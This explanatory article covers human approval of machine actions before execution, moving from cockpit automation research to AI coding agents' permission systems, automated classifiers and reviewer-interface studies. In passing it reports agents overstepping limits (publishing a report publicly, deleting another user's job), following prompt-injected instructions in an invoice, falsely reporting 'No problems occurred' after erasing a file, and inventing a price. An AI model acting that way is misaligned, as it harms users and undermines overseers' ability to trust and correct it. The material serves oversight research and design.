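# Human approval of automated decisions before execution

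## What it means to approve a machine's command before it runs

Approval before execution means that a machine works out a command but does not carry it out until a person authorises it. Airliners, air-defence systems, industrial plants and hospital software all use it in some form. So do AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that run commands and edit files on a computer. The person who decides whether to authorise the command is the reviewer, who may be a pilot, a plant operator, a doctor or a software developer.

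Under manual control a person decides what to do and does it, and under full automation a machine does both. When approval is required, the machine prepares an action, and the reviewer controls only whether the machine carries it out.

### The steps of an approval

An AI coding agent is a convenient example because nearly every step leaves text on a screen. Suppose a developer has told an agent to free up space on a server whose disk is full. The agent searches the disk, finds a folder named "old_exports" that no program has opened for a year, and writes a command to delete the folder and everything in it. This command is the proposal. It has not run yet, so the files are unchanged.

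A rule then determines whether a person must review the command. *Human in the Loop*, a developer's guide to building such agents, describes a rule under which actions rated low-risk run directly and flagged actions wait for a reviewer. Normally, a command to list the contents of a directory would run at once, while a command to delete the directory would wait. The rest of the process depends on this rule, because a reviewer cannot refuse a command that the rule has let through.

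If the rule requires a person's approval, the agent pauses and the software displays a request. The request may show only the command, or it may also give the size of the directory and the agent's reason for choosing it. GitHub, a software-hosting company, shows the reason for one narrow class of actions. According to its *About automation rationale and approvals*, when an automation proposes a change to an "issue" (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), the person sees the reason before deciding on the change.

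The developer now has to judge whether the command is what the situation calls for, and the screen shows only part of the information needed to decide. The command is well formed, and the files are old. But the developer may remember that the company's auditors want those exports in March, which isn't recorded in any file on the server.

The reviewer's answer then goes back to the agent. *Human in the Loop* allows the reviewer to modify the proposal as well as approve or reject it, so the developer could tell the agent to move the directory to an archive. Returning the answer is trivial on a laptop, but when the reviewer is in another building or the machine is an aircraft, the channel has its own delays and failures.

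Finally, the machine runs the command. The reviewer approved its text, but the effect depends on how the computer interprets that text when the command runs. If another program wrote new files into "old_exports" while the request was waiting, the command deletes those as well.

### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers call this arrangement management by consent. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a set of concepts and guidelines written at NASA, describes automation that works by itself toward goals set by a person, but needs that person's consent before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The earliest aircraft example Billings knew of was the Airbus A320. Its flight computer can hold a complete programmed descent, but the aircraft will not leave its cruising altitude until a pilot enables the descent.

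Under management by exception, the machine needs no approval and acts unless a person stops it. Billings's example is the ordinary flight management system, the computer that navigates an airliner. It flies the whole trip as programmed unless the pilots give it a new goal, which they do fairly often during descent, when air traffic control changes the route. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied the same idea in air traffic control, where proposals would let aircraft choose more of their own paths and leave controllers to manage the exceptions.

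In practice, management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Under consent the agent waits for approval, while under exception it proceeds unless the reviewer stops it. If a distracted developer goes to lunch without answering a request to delete a directory, the directory will still be there afterwards under consent, with the agent idle, but will be gone under exception.

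A single setting can determine whether a product needs a person's consent to act or only gives them a chance to object. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for a current AI agent platform, describes three "lanes". In the autonomous lane, an agent acts without approval. In the controlled lane, it acts only after a person explicitly approves. In the supervised lane, the agent submits its action and waits, and if nobody replies within a set period, the software applies a timeout action that the customer chose beforehand. If the customer chose to let the agent proceed, the supervised lane is management by exception, even if the on-screen request looks like a request for consent. If the customer chose to drop the action, the agent can proceed only if someone approves before the deadline.

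The word "consent" is more useful when it means an explicit yes to a particular proposal before anything happens. Billings saw that the word could be applied too broadly. He noted that one could argue that even the yaw damper, which continuously steadies an aircraft's nose against swinging from side to side, works by consent because the pilots can switch it off. On that reading, almost every machine with an off switch would qualify.

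### The scale of 1978

Consent and exception are adjacent levels on a longer scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how an operator on the surface and a computer might share the work of searching for, handling and recovering objects under water. Full autonomy was not yet possible for this work, and full manual control was slow and clumsy, so the interesting designs lay in between. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

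Most later writers reproduce a condensed version with ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out after a limited time unless the person vetoes it |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
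| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Management by consent is level 5. Management by exception is closest to level 6, though a pilot watching a flight management system can step in at any time, not only within a fixed window. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces part of the original three-page table, where the computer at level 6 informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The short version changes this to a restricted time. The paper also points out that its excerpt lists no function for stopping the machine, although the level makes no sense without one. Requiring approval at least makes the machine wait, whereas a veto depends on the person watching while the machine proceeds.

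The title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected. The limit matters for approval because no single level describes all of an agent's work. Deleting one directory is a single step at level 5, but an afternoon of work contains hundreds of steps, some at level 5 and most at level 7 or above.

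A designer can automate the parts of a single command separately. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In the example of the full disk, the agent listed the directories, inferred that "old_exports" was unused and settled on deletion, all by itself. The developer's approval governs only the carrying out. The developer makes the final decision, but the agent framed the question and selected the facts. Johnson and colleagues make a related objection to the ordering of the scale. A computer that only fetches options looks less autonomous than one that selects among them, but it may hold more power if it can filter the options and the person has no other way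 of learning what they were.

### Why put a person there

One argument for requiring approval is that it gives the person responsible for an action more control over it. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a review written for the US Air Force, Olson (2001) observes that the pilot in command is legally and morally responsible for the safety of the flight, yet in some aircraft cannot override everything the automation does. Researchers call this mismatch between responsibility and authority a double bind. Requiring consent reduces the mismatch because the machine cannot start the action until the responsible person agrees. However, the argument holds only if that person can refuse. Otherwise, approval shifts the blame to them without giving them any more control.

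A stronger argument, at least for ordinary work, is that the person often has information the machine lacks. Olson's review gives a small example from the flight management computer. In some aircraft, when a pilot enters a different landing runway, the computer deletes the altitude restrictions stored for the approach, because its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction. The computer cannot detect what the pilots intend or prompt them to specify it. If air traffic control has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and the aircraft will break them if the pilots miss the deletion.

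The same gap contributed to a fatal crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Controllers had cleared a Boeing 757 to fly to a point named Rozo, and the crew entered the letter "R", which the computer's database listed as a radio beacon near Bogotá. The computer turned the aircraft almost completely around, away from its destination, while it descended among mountains. A human navigator would very probably have queried that instruction. But the pilots knew where they meant to land, and according to Olson they still took almost a minute to realise that they were flying the wrong way. A reviewer who knows something the computer doesn't could therefore catch a mistaken command, but we can't infer how often that happens, because people can fail to use what they know in time.

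Requiring approval delays an action, and that delay is easiest to justify when the damage would be permanent. Supervision after the fact works well enough when someone can undo the damage. HiveMQ's guidance follows this logic, recommending the autonomous lane for easily corrected actions and the supervised lane for reversible ones. For actions such as deleting a directory that has no backup, launching a missile or injecting a drug, the last chance to correct a mistake easily is just before execution.

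Billings also favored consent because regular requests keep pilots involved in the flight and aware of what the system is about to do. He thought consent would become more important as "smart" decision-making systems entered the cockpit, since it offered a way to monitor them and moderate their influence during the long period before anyone knew how far to trust them. He said the consent must be informed, and admitted that more research was needed on how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. He warned that pilots resent tasks that exist merely to prove they are still present, and find ways around them.

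Human approval also involves a tension that the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) identified in industrial control. Designers may automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet they expect the same operator to take over when conditions become abnormal. The more advanced the system, the more crucial the operator may be. Requiring approval extends this tension to routine operation, because the person who makes the final judgement on the machine's work is the one whose judgement the machine was supposed to improve on.

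### What pilots want, and when they give it up

For *Automation management strategies*, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter asked 206 airline pilots whether they preferred management by consent, management by exception or full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and the reason they cited most was control. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some time. Many also complained that automation was too difficult to override, too easy to override, or both.

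The pilots' choices shifted towards management by exception under high time pressure or high workload, or when the task was not very critical. For uncritical tasks this is sensible, and it matches the way HiveMQ sorts actions into lanes. The shift under time pressure and workload is more troubling, because Olson's later review reports that most breakdowns in coordination between people and machines occur when both are high and the situation is unfamiliar. Pilots would thus let the machine act without prior approval in the conditions where it is most likely to need correcting.

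They may still be right to do so, because a request for consent is one more task, and an overloaded pilot may handle it badly or delay an urgent action. The survey cannot settle this because it recorded what pilots wanted and remembered but did not measure how well they judged. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) studied that question with pilots in a simulator.

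### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer needs information for the check to be more than a formality. In their redrawn version of the 1978 table, Johnson and colleagues write that a person who approves an action depends on the computer for the proposed action, the reasoning behind it and the computer's level of confidence. The developer in the example needs at least the directory's full path and some description of its contents. Even with that information, the reviewer relies on the machine's own account, which can lead to automation bias, the use of a machine's output as a substitute for looking for and weighing other evidence.

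A reviewer also needs enough time, and designers tend to underestimate how much. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, imagines an air traffic controller whose software raises an alert when a possible collision develops. The controller must drop an unrelated task, observe and understand the situation, make a decision and radio the aircraft. Sheridan asks whether there will be enough time for all of that. Some people, Sheridan notes, take much longer than average to understand a situation and act correctly, especially under stress, so a time limit that suits the average reviewer will be too short for many.

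A competent reviewer needs the ability to evaluate the particular proposal as well as general skill at the job. Olson describes how a machine's proposals can exceed that ability. In one study of a complex flight-planning aid, pilots often followed risky suggestions when the aid had left the projected track of hazardous weather out of its calculation. Olson counts this as a loss of authority, although the pilots still made the decisions. The formal right to reject a recommendation is of little use to people who cannot check how it was produced. A developer who cannot read the deletion command is in the same position.

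Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse a command and have that refusal take effect. Sometimes the controls prevent this. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 inadvertently engaged a mode that made the autopilot climb away while the crew was trying to land. The autopilot's design at the time did not let pilots override it by pushing against the controls, and 264 people died. More often, refusing is possible but inconvenient. Olson cites a study of pilots of highly automated aircraft in which more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation concerned the difficulty of reprogramming it, rather than the difficulty of taking manual control. Similarly, the developer who refuses the deletion still has a full disk. If the only alternative to approving it is an hour of sorting files by hand, the developer may not have time to refuse.

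## Which commands are sent to a person

Few developers would use a coding agent that asked for approval before every command. Current products use four main criteria to decide which commands need approval: whether anyone can undo the command, how much damage it could do, whether it acts outside the scope the user agreed to, and how uncertain the agent is about what the user wants.

### What triggers a request

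Irreversible commands are the clearest case of commands that are sent to a person. ChatGPT Work, a product of the AI company OpenAI, can operate a web browser for its user. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the product asks for confirmation before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does anything else that would be hard to undo. But a command's name doesn't show whether it is reversible. For example, deleting a folder called "old_exports" can be undone if last night's backup includes it, but is permanent if there is no backup.

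The size of the possible loss is separate from whether an action can be undone. A message with a typo can't be unsent but does almost no harm, while an hour's outage of an online shop is expensive even though the shop can be brought back online. Products usually judge the possible loss by the category of action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists examples of actions that may need extra review, including purchases, changes to security settings and the sharing of financial, health or identity information.

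A limit on where the agent can act is easier to enforce, because checking it takes little judgement. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files it can change and its access to the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to change files elsewhere or use the network. This boundary is only a rough guide to harm, since most network requests are harmless and a deletion inside the folder can destroy a week's work. But some of the worst mistakes cross it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a case inside the company. After Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing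 site.

Uncertainty is the hardest criterion to apply, because a machine can guess without indicating that it is guessing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been someone else's. Checking whether a specific piece of information is missing is more reliable. By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks a forced deletion if the target is a variable with no known value, because nobody can tell from the command what it would delete. The agent can clear the block by writing out the full path.

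### When asking is worth the cost

These criteria can be combined in one inequality. Sending a command to a person is worthwhile when pdL > c, where p is the chance that the command is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong command runs, and d is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong commands that the reviewer refuses. The loss from asking, c, includes the reviewer's time, the delay and the harm from false refusals, where the reviewer turns down a correct command.

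If the machine acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer stops a share d of the wrong commands, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the request costs c. Asking therefore pays when

p × L × d > c

Suppose one command in a thousand is wrong, a wrong command costs $50,000, and asking a person for approval costs $2. If the reviewer catches half of the wrong commands, each request prevents an average loss of $25 (0.001 × $50,000 × 0.5). If the reviewer catches only 5%, the average falls to $2.50, slightly more than the request costs. At the same 5% catch rate, if a wrong command costs $5,000 instead, each request prevents an average loss of $0.25, an eighth of its cost.

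The break-even catch rate is c / (p × L), which is 4% for the $50,000 command and 40% for the $5,000 command. A reviewer with a catch rate of 5% is therefore worth paying to check only the $50,000 command. Such a low rate is plausible, since testers in an experiment by Anthropic had a catch rate of about 5% after 50 or more requests.

L is larger when a command would do more damage or its effects are harder to undo. A backup reduces L to the work of restoring the files. Uncertainty about what the person wants raises p. Going outside the agreed area also raises p and may raise L. In practice nobody knows p or L for a single command, so the inequality is more useful for comparing kinds of command than for evaluating each one.

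The four quantities also affect one another. If extra requests make the reviewer less attentive, each one lowers d for all the others, and c should include that loss. Sending a request worth $2.50 is a net loss if it makes the reviewer careless about one worth $25.

Screening has the opposite effect, because it raises p among the commands sent to the reviewer. Among 10,000 commands with p = 0.001, about ten are wrong. If an automatic check flags 100 commands, including eight of those ten, a flagged command has an 8% chance of being wrong, and a request is worth $20 even with the poor reviewer and the $5,000 loss. However, the other two wrong commands run without review.

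The inequality compares asking for approval with acting without it, but a third option is not to offer the command. If the $50,000 command would save the user $20 of work, this third option is better, because a reviewer who catches half of the errors still leaves an expected loss of $25.

### Confirmation, supervision and refusal

AI companies differ on which actions an agent can take with the user's approval and which it can't take at all. ChatGPT Work can make a payment after the user confirms it. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, is not allowed to make purchases at all. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also prohibits it from creating accounts, executing trades and modifying system files, whatever permissions the user has given. It needs explicit permission in every mode to delete anything permanently or enter sensitive information into a website.

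Permission to visit a website is separate from permission to act there. ChatGPT Work users can approve each new site, let the software check the address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. None of these settings removes the confirmation before a payment.

OpenAI has also tried supervised operation, in which the user watches the agent instead of approving each step. In its Atlas browser, the agent paused on sensitive sites, such as banking sites, to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. This was closer to management by exception than to consent, because the user had to notice a wrong action and stop it. OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026, and its *ChatGPT agent* now directs the agent's users to ChatGPT Work. Claude in Chrome is stricter on certain websites, where it needs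 approval for every action.

Plan approval moves the decision earlier. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan, send it back, or approve it and choose whether to review each edit. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they take plans more seriously. But a plan is less specific than a command, so a developer who approves "remove unused exports" may not learn which folders the agent counts as unused until it deletes them.

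### Standing permissions

A user who gives standing permission for a class of commands is no longer asked to approve each one. For apps connected to ChatGPT, the options are "Always ask", permission to read, permission for low-risk actions, and "Allow all actions", which is available only for some apps and accounts. Mistral has an "Always allow" switch for each function of a connected app. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* recommends this setting for looking things up, and advises users to keep approving deletions and broad changes by hand until they are confident.

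Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without asking. Of the users, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had at some time clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that turns off nearly all approval requests, and 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode.

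A rule that allows every Python command is almost as broad as one that allows everything, because Python runs whatever program the agent gives it, and that program can delete files, send data over the network or start other commands. At OpenAI, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of their coworkers allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had given standing permission to a command that launches another copy of Codex with its checks switched off.

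A narrow rule avoids most of this. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends allowing a specific command, such as the one that runs a project's tests. A good standing permission covers only commands for which p × L is always low. The Python rule doesn't meet this standard because it covers both a calculation and the deletion of a database.

### How practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people who build software how they make these decisions. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

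The answers fit the four criteria fairly well. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 81.3% were more willing when the request had clear bounds. They were less willing when the request involved deletion (69.2%) or fit the task poorly (67.3%). 61.7% would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights over the computer. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the whole C drive, preferred to do justified deletions personally.

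Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work would read nothing, test the result and ship it. These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers reached through professional contacts and online communities. They show which distinctions practitioners consider important, but are weak evidence of what the same people do in practice.

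Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may trust the command, or may be tired or in a hurry. If software stops requesting approval because of those clicks, it may be treating fatigue or haste as permanent permission.

The interviews also showed that an agent's permissions can allow more than its user intends. One practitioner gave an agent access to an entire workspace but asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others too. Because it stayed within the workspace, a rule requiring approval only for actions outside the workspace would not have sent those changes to a person.

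### An automated reviewer in place of the person

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a second AI model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The current documentation from Anthropic sets out a fixed order, with some exceptions at each step:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which may allow a command, forbid it or require a request. It sets aside very broad permissions, including the Python rule, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
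2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder without further review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network operations.
4. If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.

The long default list of blocked actions includes sending sensitive data outside, changing a live production system and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Deleting "old_exports" falls under the last of these, and "free up space" would probably not count as permission for it. To permit a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. Telling the agent "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) is not enough unless the user also names the branch. A prohibition can be less specific, so "don't push" is enough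 to block a push. But unlike a written rule, a prohibition given in conversation can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation and removes the message that contained it.

The original version of the classifier worked in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on Anthropic's internal traffic. A slower check with written reasoning then re-examined whatever the first had flagged. This cut that share to 0.4% but let a few more dangerous actions through. Anthropic withheld the agent's own explanations from the classifier so that they could not lead it to a bad decision. It also withheld the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found a job number in a search or made it up. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined,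 the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as sufficient.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves a request. Users can also look through recently blocked actions and approve one for another try. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, so the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so the user gets fewer requests when the agent is uncertain.

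Codex has a similar arrangement called Auto-review, but most actions stay inside the sandbox, where no reviewer examines them. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, so it can check where a job number came from but is more exposed to persuasion.

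Both designs change which commands reach a person. The three requests in the snapshot came from cases where the agent had no acceptable alternative, and these were not necessarily the three most dangerous actions. If the automated reviewer wrongly approves a harmful command, that command never reaches the user. An agent that looks for another route after a refusal may also find one the user would have rejected. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, saw it stop asking and continue, and could not tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

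### The spread of auto mode, and what people still review

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) gives 10 July as the date of its general release. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though large organisations still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would also default to auto mode on those plans the next week. By late November it was the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan, except for organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law, which still start with manual approval.

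In the announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This fits the inequality, because a large L can justify a careful check that would not be worthwhile for routine work. The advice works only if the person remembers to leave auto mode and then makes the check.

Some customers also have a person review similar actions, according to interviews in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied users. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro said he runs auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health had configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. At the software company Gusto, Chad Kunsman leaves auto mode when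 a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each action himself, weighing the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

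## What the reviewer is shown

After a rule has sent a command to a person, the reviewer has to judge it from whatever the request displays. Software can present the same command in very different ways. Suppose a coding agent has downloaded a project and wants to run "python3 setup.py", a common way to install a program written in Python. The request could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the developer might see | What the developer still has to find out |
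|---|---|---|
| Raw command | "python3 setup.py" | What the program in that file does |
| Description of the effect | "Adds 14 files and changes your terminal settings" | Whether the description is complete |
| Plan | "Install the project, run its tests, fix what fails" | How the agent will carry out each step |
| Full history | Every file the agent has read and every command it has run | Which earlier steps matter now |
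| Graphic | A tree of folders with the changed files marked | What changed inside each file |
| Recommendation with reasons | "Safe to run, because this is the standard installer" | Whether the reason is true and sufficient |

### How exact text can hide an effect

The command "python3 setup.py" runs the file setup.py with the Python interpreter. By convention this file installs a package, but it can contain any program. If someone edits the file so that it also deletes the developer's photographs, the command on the screen stays the same. The developer could open the file and read it, but the file may run other files, or download more code and run that.

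Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found this command in a real complaint about an AI agent. They also describe a request that was hard to judge for the opposite reason. A user had asked Codex to replace one word in a file. For this one change, the approval screen displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, searched the file for both words and ignored any failure of that search. The screen also had an option to stop asking about "sed -i", the command that made the replacement, although that command can rewrite any file the agent can change.

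Both examples come from an analysis of 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information for a sound decision (a few reports had both problems). People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many requests are uninformative. But the reports do show that people have approved harmful commands they had no practical way of understanding.

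The same reports are a reason to distrust an agent's plain-language description of the effect, though asking for one is an obvious remedy. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

Zhong and colleagues instead built a file system, YoloFS, that records the effects directly. When the agent runs a command, YoloFS puts the file changes in a holding area and leaves the real files alone. The agent sees the changes as if they had been made and can continue working. At the end, the user sees a list of the files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. The user therefore decides after the command has run but before the real files change, and no longer has to predict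 what "python3 setup.py" will do.

On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions for the user. These figures don't measure how often a person reading the list of changes would spot a bad one. YoloFS also can't undo a leak if a program reads a password and sends it somewhere, so it has to request permission before allowing access to sensitive files. It has no control over emails or payments.

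### Four screens for the same requests

Sometimes a reviewer can fully understand the pending command and still wrongly approve it, because the evidence against it lies in something the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the company's auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the recipient and the agent is allowed to send files. To see that the file should not be sent, the reviewer must know how the agent made it and remember the restriction.

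Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests:

- The plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instruction and a complete record of the agent's steps in time order.
- The consequence screen, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the result of the pending action.

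In the invoice example, the consequence screen showed the user's instruction word for word at the top. It highlighted the two earlier steps that mattered and let the reviewer open them. A statement just above the buttons began, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The screen did not label the request as a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the statement with the instruction.

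The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each screen. After two practice rounds, each person decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total. The requests concerned email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step task.

| Screen | Wrong requests approved | Correct requests refused | Median decision time |
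|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The catch rate was 45.0% with the plain prompt, 67.5% with the log and 75.8% with the consequence screen. The log gave people more information than the plain prompt, which accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points gained. The consequence screen held the same facts as the log, so the remaining 8.3 points came from better organisation.

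The benefit of organisation is much less certain. After allowing for differences between participants and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. Their 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their model, ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With 20 people per screen, the study could not establish whether the consequence screen is considerably better than the log at preventing wrong approvals or no better.

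The benefit of information is clearer, but the log added the user's instruction and the agent's history at the same time, so this experiment can't show which helped more. Much of the benefit may come from simply seeing the words "summary totals only" again. A separate test of the software that tracked the agent's steps suggests that much depends on the instruction. When the researchers stopped the software from comparing each action with the user's restriction, it detected only 38% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and its false alarms tripled.

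With the extra information on the consequence screen, the median decision took about twice as long as with the plain prompt, and people's ratings of their workload rose from 27.3 to 43.0. They also wrongly refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, up from 10. The consequence screen was about five seconds faster per decision than the log, with an interval that just excludes zero. Arranging the facts spared people some of the work of piecing them together, though they still had to read them.

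The consequence screen gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a small diagram might work better. This is a guess about what to study next, since there were only 30 such decisions per screen.

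All the statements participants read were correct. In a real product, the tracking software would have to produce them, and it would sometimes fail. The version that Hossain and colleagues built records the agent's actions rather than its account of them. When the agent writes a new file, the software links it to everything used to make it, so "report.csv" is linked to the raw invoices. In a test without human reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to decide the other six. When the researchers hid part of the record, it caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the summary might well approve the rest. No one has yet tested how people respond to a summary that is wrong.

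The researchers also let the software block actions by itself whenever it found a violation or lacked evidence. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small open AI model and from 58 to 7 with another, while each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The software stopped nearly nine in ten harmful actions, whereas people using the best screen refused three in four. The two tests were not designed to be compared, but the results support letting software block the clear violations and sending people the cases where evidence is missing.

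### Reading a long record of an agent's work

A chronological log is useful only if the reviewer finds the relevant entry. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people search such records, called traces. The agent was Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft program that operates a web browser. In the second and third studies, people judged finished answers instead of pending commands, but they still had to look for mistakes in the agent's work using the record of its steps.

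In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks at once and supervised it through its normal interface, which showed a written trace, screenshots and a live view of the browser. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. One participant ordering food read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

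The participants found the trace long and repetitive, so for the second study the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A short text linked each claim to a screenshot. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, 12 participants (eight from the first study) recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also spent longest on the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

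The participants' explanations help account for the flowchart's poor result. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. It often was, since going to the aquarium's website, finding the prices and comparing the totals is the right way to answer the question. The agent went wrong in carrying out the process, when it made up a price. Plan approval has the same weakness, because a reviewer can judge from a plan whether the agent has understood the task, but not whether it will carry out each step properly.

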